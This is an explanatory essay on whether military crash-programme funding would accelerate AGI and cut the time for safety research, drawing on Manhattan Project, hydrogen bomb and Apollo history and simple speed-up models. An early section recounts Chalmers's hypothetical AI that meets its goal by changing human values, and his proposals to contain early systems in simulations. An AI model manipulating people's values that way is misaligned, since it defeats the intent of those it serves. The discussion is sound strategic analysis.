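# Military funding as an accelerator of AI development, and the time it leaves for safety research

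## The argument and its steps

Military budgets paid for several of the best-known technical projects of the twentieth century. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and the US defence research agency ARPA built ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. One argument based on cases like these is that governments will put large amounts of military money into artificial intelligence (AI) once a very powerful form of it looks feasible. This money would speed up development and leave researchers less time to make the technology safe. The practical conclusion is that safety research should start early, before governments take a serious interest.

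The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which is expensive. A state that wanted AGI quickly might therefore try a crash programme, a large, urgent, state-funded push to build one technology within a few years, like the Manhattan Project. If the argument is right, anyone who plans safety research on the assumption that AI will keep advancing at its present pace may have less time than they expect.

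### What safety research tries to achieve

AI safety researchers want capable AI systems to act as people intend, and want people to be able to notice and step in when a system does not. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discussed several ways to do this, two of which illustrate the work.

One approach is to give a system the right values. Engineers who program a system directly may be able to write its goals as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. When the system learns, as today's models do, engineers have only indirect control. They choose its starting state and learning method, and which actions to reward. Even a goal that sounds sensible can go wrong. Chalmers imagined a system that has the goal of ensuring human values are fulfilled and achieves it by changing those values.

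Another approach is to test a system before it can do damage. Chalmers suggested creating the first such systems inside a simulated world, where they could act freely without directly affecting our world, and checking that they were benign before giving them wider access. He also suggested giving early systems a strong aversion to building successors, so that people could study one generation before allowing the next. Because such constraints might slow the path to advanced AI, as he conceded, a developer in a hurry has a reason to skip them.

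### Paying for research and buying products

An army can use AI without funding AI research. Public procurement, as the World Economic Forum (2019) describes it, covers everything that governments pay private companies to provide, from office software to contracts for running services. When an army buys a finished product, the developer has already invented it, and the army can test it before paying. When an army funds research, nobody yet knows whether the work will succeed, and the state bears much of the loss if it fails. The argument depends on research funding because such funding can bring about work that no company would have risked on its own.

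A government's promise to buy something that does not exist yet can have some of the same effect as a research grant. The World Economic Forum raised the idea of governments offering to buy a less-than-best version of "super-AI", as a second prize for developers who had not won outright. The offer was meant to calm the race by making it less winner-takes-all, but it would also encourage more groups to invest.

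### The five claims

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At some point, a technology looks feasible to a government.
2. The government then funds it heavily for military reasons.
3. The money speeds up development.
4. Safety research does not speed up as much.
5. So safety work must be well advanced before the money arrives.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that AGI is 20 years away at the present pace and that the necessary safety work will take 15. At that pace, the safety researchers finish five years before AGI arrives. Now suppose that a government starts a crash programme in year 5 and triples the speed of development. The remaining 15 years of development take five, and AGI arrives in year 10. The safety researchers have five years to do the remaining ten years' worth of work. If the programme also makes them one and a half times as fast, they complete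 seven and a half years' worth and leave two and a half undone. To finish on time, they would have had to start two and a half years earlier.

If the programme had tripled the speed of safety research as well, they would have finished in three years and four months, comfortably ahead of AGI. More generally, let D be the development work left when the money arrives and S the safety work left, both measured in years at the old pace. If the money multiplies the speed of development by a and the speed of safety research by b, safety research finishes in time when

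S/b ≤ D/a

When a and b are equal, this reduces to S ≤ D, the condition that applied before the funding, so speed alone does not change which side finishes first. Claim 4 therefore matters at least as much as claim 3, though claim 3 tends to get more attention.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that are not in the list. One is that developers will go ahead without waiting for the safety work. The other is that safety research done years in advance will still apply to the technology when it arrives.

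### Early versions

The pieces of the argument appeared separately, over several years, and most of the early authors wanted them for some other purpose.

One part of the argument comes from a footnote by Chalmers. He describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's military academy, about the "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. They considered whether the US military or another part of the government might try to prevent the creation of human-level or more capable AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created such AI first. Chalmers added that one might expect an AI arms race at some point, once people grasped the potential consequences.

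This gives a government a motive for claim 2, and something close to claim 1, although Chalmers's race begins with a grasp of the consequences rather than a judgement that the technology is feasible. The footnote doesn't mention budgets or safety researchers running out of time. In the main text, Chalmers did warn that competition, including military competition, might lead people to ignore safety constraints. But neglect is a different problem from a shortage of time, since a developer can neglect safety even with decades to spare.

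Chalmers had acknowledged that people might choose to restrict or slow the development of AI. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation concerned with advanced AI, replied that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, and that an arms race could give states reasons to pursue even very dangerous research.

Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay "When Will AI Be Created?", written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), added money and speed to the argument. It listed events that could speed up or slow down progress and make forecasts unreliable. One was a "Sputnik moment". The Soviet satellite of 1957 showed the public that space flight was possible, set off a race between the superpowers and led both governments to fund long-term space projects. Muehlhauser thought a similar event in AI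 might make it clear to governments that smarter-than-human AI was inevitable and start a race to build it. This covers claims 1 to 3, though the prize he had in mind was economic and technological as well as geopolitical. He did not discuss how such a race would affect the time left for safety research. In a footnote he expressed a doubt, noting that the United States had not pursued extraordinary advantage during the years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

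The fullest early version of the argument is Brian Tomasik's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), which he revised until 2016. Tomasik thought it unlikely that the militaries of powerful countries would let private AI research continue indefinitely. He wrote that the US military would at some point confiscate the leading project from a company such as Google, unless the military was already ahead in secret. The 2016 text cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET as evidence that the US government makes technical breakthroughs when it tries hard. It also includes a version of claim 3, that arms races generally speed up innovation, and the familiar warning that competitors cut back on safety to improve their chances of winning.

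A friend of Tomasik's made the link to time, worrying that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might start the race earlier and leave less time to prepare and to work on safety. This worry contains every part of the argument except its conclusion, that safety research should start early. The friend instead advised keeping quiet about the idea, advice that Tomasik mostly resisted.

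When Tomasik first posted *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one reader, the economist James Miller, took the point about haste further. He quoted his own book *Singularity Rising*, in which rival nations "might go full throttle" even while understanding that haste could destroy the world. On this view, a government could know exactly how much safety work remained and still refuse to wait for it.

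Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains only part of the argument. In the closest passage, Bostrom writes that once prestigious scientists commonly believed there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was near, the major intelligence agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. If political leaders took the danger seriously, it might instead regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. This is a good statement of claim 1, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later gave scientific consensus the same role in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. But Bostrom's passage describes surveillance and control, which need not bring more funding. A government may fund a project lavishly after nationalising it, but not if it outlaws the work. Elsewhere in the book,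 Bostrom expects that a promising project would attract more investment and that rival powers would join in, but he doesn't make military budgets the cause.

Bostrom wrote in this passage that AI research needs only a personal computer and would therefore be hard to monitor. But frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, now depends on enormous quantities of compute. This makes the leading projects easier for a state to find. It also gives a state something to spend money on, which makes claim 3 more plausible than it would be if progress depended mainly on a clever programmer with a laptop.

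### What would count against each claim

Claims 1 to 4 are empirical, and history or current events could show any of them to be wrong.

Claim 1 fails if there is no identifiable point at which a government comes to see the technology as feasible, or if that point comes too late to matter. One reader of Tomasik's essay thought governments might overlook AGI until somebody had built it. Tomasik himself allowed for a breakthrough so sudden that nobody foresaw it. *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) called Bostrom's passage politically naive for assuming that technology firms were not already tied to the national security system. If they are, a government may become more involved gradually, without making a decision that marks the start.

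The most direct evidence against claim 2 would be a government that clearly believed a technology was within reach and still spent little on it. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez published, her guest said AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US Department of Defense's budget and described the contest with China as a competition to adopt AI, not an arms race. This counts against claim 2 only if US officials already think AGI is feasible. If they do not, the belief that is supposed to trigger heavy spending is not yet in place. A government may also have less need to own the technology than the bomb analogy suggests. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI might be an ingredient in thousands of different products, and that a state can keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that supplies it.

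Apart from any doubts about the money, there are reasons to doubt the military motive. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a workshop where participants forecast what would happen if a project led by the US government were the first to build a highly advanced AI system. They gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it, rather than a civilian agency. A government that thinks hard about the military stakes may also decide not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the two beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence also make the race catastrophically dangerous. Those beliefs are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this.

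Cases in which governments spent heavily and got little extra speed would weaken Claim 3. The money might arrive before anyone has defined the remaining problems well enough to put large teams on them, a stage that some scholars call the runway. Public money could also crowd out private research, by displacing it or by bidding up the price of scarce staff and equipment. Secrecy might limit the gain in speed too. Bostrom had argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik pointed out that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, but he could not tell which effect would be larger.

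A crash programme in which safety work kept pace would count against claim 4. The budget that buys compute for developers can also buy it for safety researchers, and a government can attach terms to its funding. The World Economic Forum suggested that governments use procurement in this way, by requiring any supplier of super-AI to address the potential problems. Evidence that such terms had worked in earlier programmes would also count against the claim, as would evidence that safety research splits easily into parts that many people could work on at once.

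Claim 5 is advice, so no observation can refute it outright, but it assumes that early safety work keeps its value. If the methods that make current models safer turned out to come almost entirely from experiments on recent models, with little contribution from papers a decade older, an early start would help little even if claims 1 to 4 were all true. Chalmers's pages on values contain a small example of this risk. They discuss writing a utility function into a system, which is a plan for engineers who program its goals by hand, but developers now train their models instead.

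## What leads a government to fund a crash programme

According to the argument, a technology will attract heavy military funding once it looks feasible. With the atomic bomb, however, nearly four years passed between the discovery that made it conceivable and full American funding. Feasibility on paper was not enough to trigger a crash programme. The trigger here means the event or judgement that moves a government from small exploratory funding to such a programme.

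### The American decision on the atomic bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms hit by neutrons broke into two roughly equal parts, a process physicists named fission. Each splitting atom releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Scientists in several countries soon saw that a runaway chain reaction might make a bomb.

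The Hungarian refugee Leó Szilárd helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt took two months to see the friend who was carrying the letter. At their meeting he worried about finding the money, but by breakfast the next day he had agreed that the United States could not let Hitler alone have atomic bombs. He appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards. The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000.

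*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Its members also had little evidence to persuade a sceptic. Enrico Fermi, who led the chain-reaction experiments, thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely. American physicists were thinking mainly about slow neutrons, which split uranium more readily but would let a bomb blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. In May 1941 a review panel told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. Bush wanted evidence that the work would be useful during the war, and a second panel, in July, could not provide it.

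The British had better evidence. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, would need a pound or two of it. An earlier published estimate had been in tons. The British government set up a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check their calculation. By July 1941 its members had concluded that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

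According to Ord, Briggs filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, the most forceful of the American nuclear physicists, about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, had already received a draft through their London office within days of that disappointing July review, as Gosling records. The familiar story that the report lay unread therefore needs some qualification, although Briggs did keep the findings from the scientists who could have argued for them.

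Conant's change of mind shows the report's effect. He had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. In September 1941, he told his colleagues that they had now shown him plans for a definite and effective weapon, and that "we must do it first" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014). The fear of Germany dated back to Einstein's letter, but it became a reason to spend only when Conant believed that such a weapon could be built.

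Even then the commitment came in steps. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible, but not beyond research and development. In November another panel estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war in December, and Roosevelt approved the panel's findings in January. In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge, and the project gained top priority for scarce materials. Ord dates full commitment from that month. By his figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before then and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

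Gosling concludes that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project", and the dates support this. The government acted before it had physical proof. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium facilities. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day. The estimates that had persuaded Washington were also badly wrong. The MAUD Committee thought that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

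Well-placed advocates were probably the most important cause in the American case. Fear of a rival was present from the start, so it cannot explain the delay by itself, and the British calculation existed for over a year before it changed anything in Washington. But the advocates needed that calculation to make a convincing case, and the country's entry into the war made their job much easier.

### The Soviet Union and Germany

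John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned what was in it. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), gives two reasons why the Soviet government did not act on it. German troops were driving towards Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years could not stop them. Lavrentii Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, also suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a KGB officer as saying Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work that "had no future".

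Reports of German research led Stalin to approve a small project in September 1942. It had about 20 scientists in 1943 and was still small in May 1945, when Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, were asking for another 400 people. By then Soviet spies had supplied many details about the Manhattan Project, and they soon reported the planned date of the first test.

The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a special committee under Beria to build a bomb. It gave the special committee its own staff and budget, and forbade outsiders to interfere with the new atomic directorate or ask about its work without permission. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1951, according to Holloway, more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, about half of them finding and mining uranium.

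Ord treats this expansion as a response to proof that the bomb worked. Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival now had the bomb, and according to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway thinks the American monopoly worried Stalin more than the bomb itself. The effects of proof and rivalry are hard to separate, but Soviet leaders had known of the American project for years without hurrying, so a rival's effort had not been enough to move them. I therefore think proof of feasibility was the main trigger here, and rivalry was the reason for wanting the bomb.

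Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and the German army had been funding uranium research since September 1939. In December 1941, as the campaign in Russia went wrong, an order went out to stop research that would not yield results in time for the war, and the army handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, what a bomb would require, and Heisenberg named a very small sum. Speer later recalled, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that the physicists themselves "didn't want to put much into it".

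Popp, de Klerk and Reed argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (2026) that Germany never started a bomb programme that could have failed. No German physicist wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for a large commitment. The historian Mark Walker, whose account they dispute, thinks that the scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed, and that a new wonder weapon had low priority while Germany seemed to be winning. Both sides agree that the state never attempted the industrial effort needed to build a bomb.

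Lack of money only partly explains the decision. After giving up on the bomb, Speer backed the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks, some 200 times the estimated budget of the wartime nuclear work. Popp and colleagues estimate that the V-2 burdened the German economy about as heavily as the Manhattan Project burdened the American one. They think a uranium bomb would still have been out of Germany's reach, and a few plutonium bombs only barely possible. But Speer never had to weigh a serious proposal for a bomb, because nobody with a credible estimate pushed for one.

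### The hydrogen bomb and the Moon landing

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. American work on it went slowly until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. They still advised against building it. A month later Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, gave almost the same odds, better than 50–50, but urged President Truman to go ahead at the highest priority (Strauss 1949, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*).

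Like Strauss, the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wanted a crash programme. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into the programme. Supporters argued that the Soviets would eventually build the weapon whatever the Americans did. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue. In a letter that day (*Papers of Harry S Truman*, 1950), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department.

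In August 1950, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, wrote in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible. Fear of the Soviet Union mattered most in Truman's decision to pursue one, and advocates of the weapon made sure he felt the pressure.

The Moon programme also began with a rival. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States created its civilian space agency, NASA, the next year. But President Eisenhower left office in January 1961 without committing the country to a Moon landing. John F. Kennedy made that commitment in May 1961, more than three years after Sputnik and six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy had asked for a space goal that the United States could reach first. The rocket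 engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a landing because the Soviets, too, would need a far more powerful rocket than any they had.

When Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon, Americans had spent about 15 minutes in space. Engineers judged that a landing was possible, but they had not come close to demonstrating it. Apollo's main purpose was prestige, which complicates the claim that governments spend for military reasons. Its peak annual cost was still about 0.4% of US GDP, roughly the same as the Manhattan Project's, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on how to tell when AGI is within reach of a crash programme.

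### Funding as an all-pay auction

Ord compares funding for an unproven weapon to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. A government chooses how much to commit, and if that turns out to be too little, it loses everything it committed and gets no weapon.

A simple version of the calculation shows why governments hesitated. Suppose that a weapon is worth V to a government, that the programme costs B, and that the chance of success at that price is p. On average, the programme is worth funding only if

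pV > B

A government has more reason to fund a crash programme once another country has shown that the weapon can be built. For example, a weapon might be worth 10 units and cost 2 to develop. If the government puts the chance of success at 10%, the expected return is 1 and the programme is not worth funding. It breaks even at 20%. If another country then detonates such a weapon and the estimate rises to 90%, the expected return is 9 for the same cost, although the weapon is no more valuable and no easier to build.

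Ord calls this a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It mattered so much because early estimates of what a bomb would take varied too widely for anyone to be sure whether it was years or decades away. Beria, like a bidder facing this uncertainty, feared being tricked into a worthless project until Hiroshima removed that fear. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own work too if it had had good information about the American programme in 1942.

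A feared rival changes the calculation in another way. Let L be the harm that a government expects to avoid by having the weapon if its enemy gets one. The condition becomes

p(V + L) > B

In the example, a 10% chance is now worth taking if L is greater than 10. A government that is afraid enough can therefore decide to fund a programme without proof that it will work, which is roughly what happened with the hydrogen bomb. Strauss and the scientific advisers had similar values for p, but they disagreed about what the weapon was worth and how dangerous it would be to go without it.

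The auction comparison is weak because governments need not place their whole bid at once. The United States paid $6,000, then some millions, then hundreds of millions, and it could have stopped after any disappointing result. A government can use small early payments to learn whether to make larger ones. This makes heavy spending easier to begin than the comparison suggests, and its trigger harder to date.

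### The runway

The chance of success also depends on how far the science has advanced. Levin and Maas point out that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so the government would not have known what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists could divide the work into tasks for different teams, such as separating uranium isotopes and shaping the explosive charges.

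Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how far a research problem can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of insights that each depend on the last, so hiring thousands of scientists will not produce them much sooner. As the surface area grows, money buys more progress. The runway is the stage at which the main theoretical breakthroughs are in place and the remaining problems are defined well enough for massive funding to solve them in a few years.

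They expect a government to behave quite differently once it thinks that enough money would get it to AGI quickly. Until then, it gives up little by cooperating with other states. After that, it also has to assume that its rivals can do the same, so p and L rise together in the auction. It may then start a crash programme at once, even if it is unsure about the science and had no wish to dominate anyone.

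The paper sets out three scenarios for AGI:

- **The runway lies ahead.** Researchers still need some basic discoveries before a crash programme could succeed. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely in 2020.
- **The field is already on it.** Existing methods would reach AGI with enough computing power, data and engineering, whether or not governments have noticed.
- **There is no runway.** One last insight, cheap to put into practice, suddenly turns existing systems into AGI. Massive funding never becomes especially useful.

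They then propose six signals that the surface area is growing. The table applies them to AI in 2026.

| Signal | What to look for | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | A list of separate problems whose solutions would add up to AGI | Partial. Developers can name gaps, such as learning on the job and reliability over long tasks, but do not agree that the list is complete |
| Production function | A known relationship between inputs, such as compute and data, and performance | Partial. Developers can forecast some measures of performance from compute and data, but not the point at which a model becomes AGI |
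| Capital intensiveness | Progress that depends on things money can buy quickly, more than on rare talent | Strong. Compute is a main cost of frontier AI, though top researchers remain scarce |
| Parallelism | Several ways round each obstacle that teams can try at once | Strong. Developers combine larger training runs, training by trial and error, and more computation when a model answers |
| Feedback speed | Quick tests of whether an idea works | Mixed. Computers can check code and mathematics quickly, but large training runs and physical experiments take much longer |
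| Behaviour of key actors | Sudden changes in what companies and governments spend or do | Strong among companies, weaker among governments |

The last signal has changed the most. In 2020 Levin and Maas observed that no AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding. They took this as evidence that the field had not reached the runway, because rich technology companies would be investing far more if AGI were within sprinting distance. Several of those companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year or more on AI infrastructure. They also noted that OpenAI had avoided strong public claims about whether its methods would lead to AGI. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

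There is now more sign than in 2020 that the United States or China fears the other will develop AGI first. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It still seems true, as in 2020, that no government is publicly known to have started a state-run AGI effort on that scale.

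By the paper's reasoning, these changes make it more likely that the field is on the runway or close to it. They also count somewhat against the scenario with no runway, because large spending has produced progress. But investment is a less reliable signal than it was for the atomic bomb, which was worth nothing until it worked. A company can earn money from AI systems that fall well short of AGI. Heavy spending shows that investors expect valuable products, and they could be right even if AGI still requires some essential discovery.

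The amount a government would have to spend has changed too. Levin and Maas loosely defined a crash programme as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, and suggested about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively beyond the private sector. If a company already spends $100 billion a year, even ten times that would be $1 trillion, or roughly 3% of US GDP. That is about eight times the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. If a government waits for clear proof, companies may already have funded much of the work a crash programme would do.

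## How money turns into speed

A government that spends ten times as much on a project rarely finishes it in a tenth of the time, because some tasks have to wait for others and the best people may already be working on the problem. A simple formula shows how much these limits matter.

### A simple model

Suppose a technology is T years away at the present rate of spending, and a government multiplies that rate by m. Some of the remaining work is serial, meaning its steps must be done in order, so extra people or money barely shorten it. This serial work takes up a share s of the T years. Many teams can do the rest of the work in parallel.

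Even parallel work seldom speeds up in proportion to spending. The second thousand researchers on a project will probably be less experienced than the first thousand, and some of them will duplicate one another's work. The model therefore makes parallel work m^λ times as fast, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, ten times the money makes parallel work ten times as fast. If λ is 0, the money makes no difference. The new time to completion is

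T × [s + (1 − s)/m^λ]

For example, suppose T is 10 years, m is 100, λ is 0.5 and s is 0.3. Three of the ten years are serial and don't shrink. The other seven shrink by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, to 0.7 years. The technology arrives after 3.7 years, so development is about 2.7 times as fast.

These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured λ or s for AGI, and different guesses give very different answers. The table shows how many years a ten-year project would take with 100 times the money.

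| Serial share | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| s = 0.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| s = 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

λ makes a big difference when little of the work is serial, but when most of it is serial, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 saves only a year and a half. No budget can bring the time below s × T, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/s, a limit known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. With s at 0.3, the limit is 3.3, so a crash programme that triples the speed of development, as in the earlier hypothetical example, is already close to it.

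The first large increase in spending also saves the most time. With λ at 0.5 and s at 0.3, the ten years fall to 5.2 with ten times the money, 3.7 with a hundred times, and 3.2 with a thousand times. If private companies have already supplied the first tenfold increase, a government that supplies the next one saves a year and a half rather than nearly five years.

A programme that spends 100 times as much a year and finishes in 3.7 years instead of ten costs 37 times as much in total. A government would need a strong reason to pay that much more for a result 6.3 years sooner, and war is the obvious one.

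A research problem with a large surface area has a small s and a large λ. Levin and Maas loosely define a sprint down the runway as one that shortens a path of a decade or more to about three and a half years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in Apollo. For a ten-year path, the shorter schedule requires an s below 0.35, and the longer one an s below 0.8. So two people could agree that AI is on the runway and still disagree about whether a crash programme would save two years or six.

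A government can reduce the serial share of the work by trying several approaches at once, or by cutting out steps such as safety checks.

### The Manhattan Project

By Ord's figures, the United States spent about 120 times as much on the atomic bomb in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. If λ was 0.5 and s was 0.3, the formula implies that the work done in the later three years would have taken about eight years at the earlier rate of spending.

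That can't be right. At the old rate of about $5 million a year, the government would have needed more than 350 years to pay for the project. Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, accounted for a fifth of the cost and would have taken about 70 years to pay for. The formula works only if the smaller programme would have built the bomb in a reasonable time, but the bomb had a high minimum price. The formula fits AI better, because companies would go on developing it without a crash programme.

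According to Ord, the whole American atomic bomb project cost about 0.75% of one year's GDP, and half of the money was spent in 1944 alone. It was a huge sum for one weapon but equal to only nine days of American spending on the war. About two thirds of the project's money paid for construction. Of the total budget, 60% went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated uranium-235.

All the scientific work came to only 8%, half of it at Los Alamos. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and most of the labour over the three years went into building the plants. This kind of construction has a λ fairly close to 1, since a second crew can put up a second building while the first crew is working on the first.

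The project also spent money to avoid waiting for results. Suppose there are four untested ways to separate uranium, each of which takes two years to try and has a 50% chance of working. A government that tries them one at a time, stopping when one works, will need 3.75 years on average. If it tries all four together, it will need two. In both cases the chance that at least one method works is about 94%. Trying them together costs a little over twice as much on average and takes just over half the time. The money reduces s here because it lets a team start on the second method before knowing whether the first has failed.

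The Manhattan Project did this repeatedly. It built one plant to separate uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces it as a gas through porous barriers, and another to separate it with magnets. Each took about a quarter of the project's budget. The project also developed uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time and, by Ord's account, finished the first of each within three days of each other. The uranium process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and produced fewer bombs. The United States could have saved most of its money by choosing plutonium alone, but nobody could be sure of that in 1942. When the plutonium bomb later ran into a serious problem, the uranium bomb was useful insurance.

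Haste did lead the project to abandon one promising method. Spinning uranium gas in centrifuges was the most obvious way to separate its isotopes, but the American team settled on a basic design early, tried only small changes to it, and gave up. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with techniques that had existed all along. These centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A slower programme might have discovered this, but it would probably not have had a bomb by 1945.

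Scientists were the hardest resource to buy more of. Ord quotes an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 of them worked on the project across the country. Their salaries cost little compared with the plants, but good physicists were scarce, and radar and other wartime projects needed them too. The United States had an unusually large supply because its universities were well funded and Hitler had driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe. No government could have added many more elite scientists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war.

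The plutonium bomb shows how much could depend on a few experts. Reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that would set off the chain reaction too early in a simple bomb, so the designers had to use implosion, in which surrounding explosives crush the plutonium inwards at great speed. Ord thinks implosion would probably not have worked in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Work that only a handful of people can do is much like serial work, even if its steps could in principle be done in parallel. The 8% cost share therefore badly understates how much the schedule depended on science.

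A large budget also did not protect anyone against a mistaken measurement. German and British physicists both concluded that graphite was no good for slowing neutrons in a reactor, perhaps because their samples were impure. The Americans told the British about the error, but the Germans never found it and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. More money might have paid for a second set of measurements, but only if someone had thought they were worth making.

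### Apollo

Apollo took longer and cost much more in total. The first landing came in July 1969, eight years and two months after Kennedy's commitment in May 1961. The space-policy analyst Casey Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, put the cost at $25.8 billion in the dollars of the day. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* attributes $20.6 billion of this to direct spending between 1960 and 1973, and the rest to things such as ground facilities, the tracking network and civil servants' salaries. Including the robotic Moon probes and Project Gemini, which rehearsed techniques that Apollo needed, the whole lunar effort cost $28 billion, or about $288 billion in 2019 dollars.

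Figures for Apollo's share of the economy differ by a factor of more than seven, but they are mostly compatible because they measure different things.

| Share | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 0.4% of GDP | Apollo's spending in its peak year with GDP that year |
| About 0.75% of GDP | All of NASA's spending in 1966 with GDP that year |
| 4.4% of the federal budget | All of NASA's spending in 1966 with total federal spending |
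| About 3% of one year's GDP | Apollo's spending over its whole life with a single year's GDP |

Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* reports the lowest figure, which comes from a comparison by the US Congress's research staff. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives the 4.4% share of the federal budget. Federal spending was a little over 17% of GDP in 1966, so that share was about 0.75% of GDP. The 3% follows from Dreier's estimate that a programme taking the same share of the economy would have cost $641 billion in 2019, when US GDP was about $21 trillion.

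Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about the same share of GDP at their peak, but Apollo's total share was about four times as large because it lasted much longer. Anyone who uses these cases to estimate what a government might spend on AI should say whether the figure is for one year or the whole programme.

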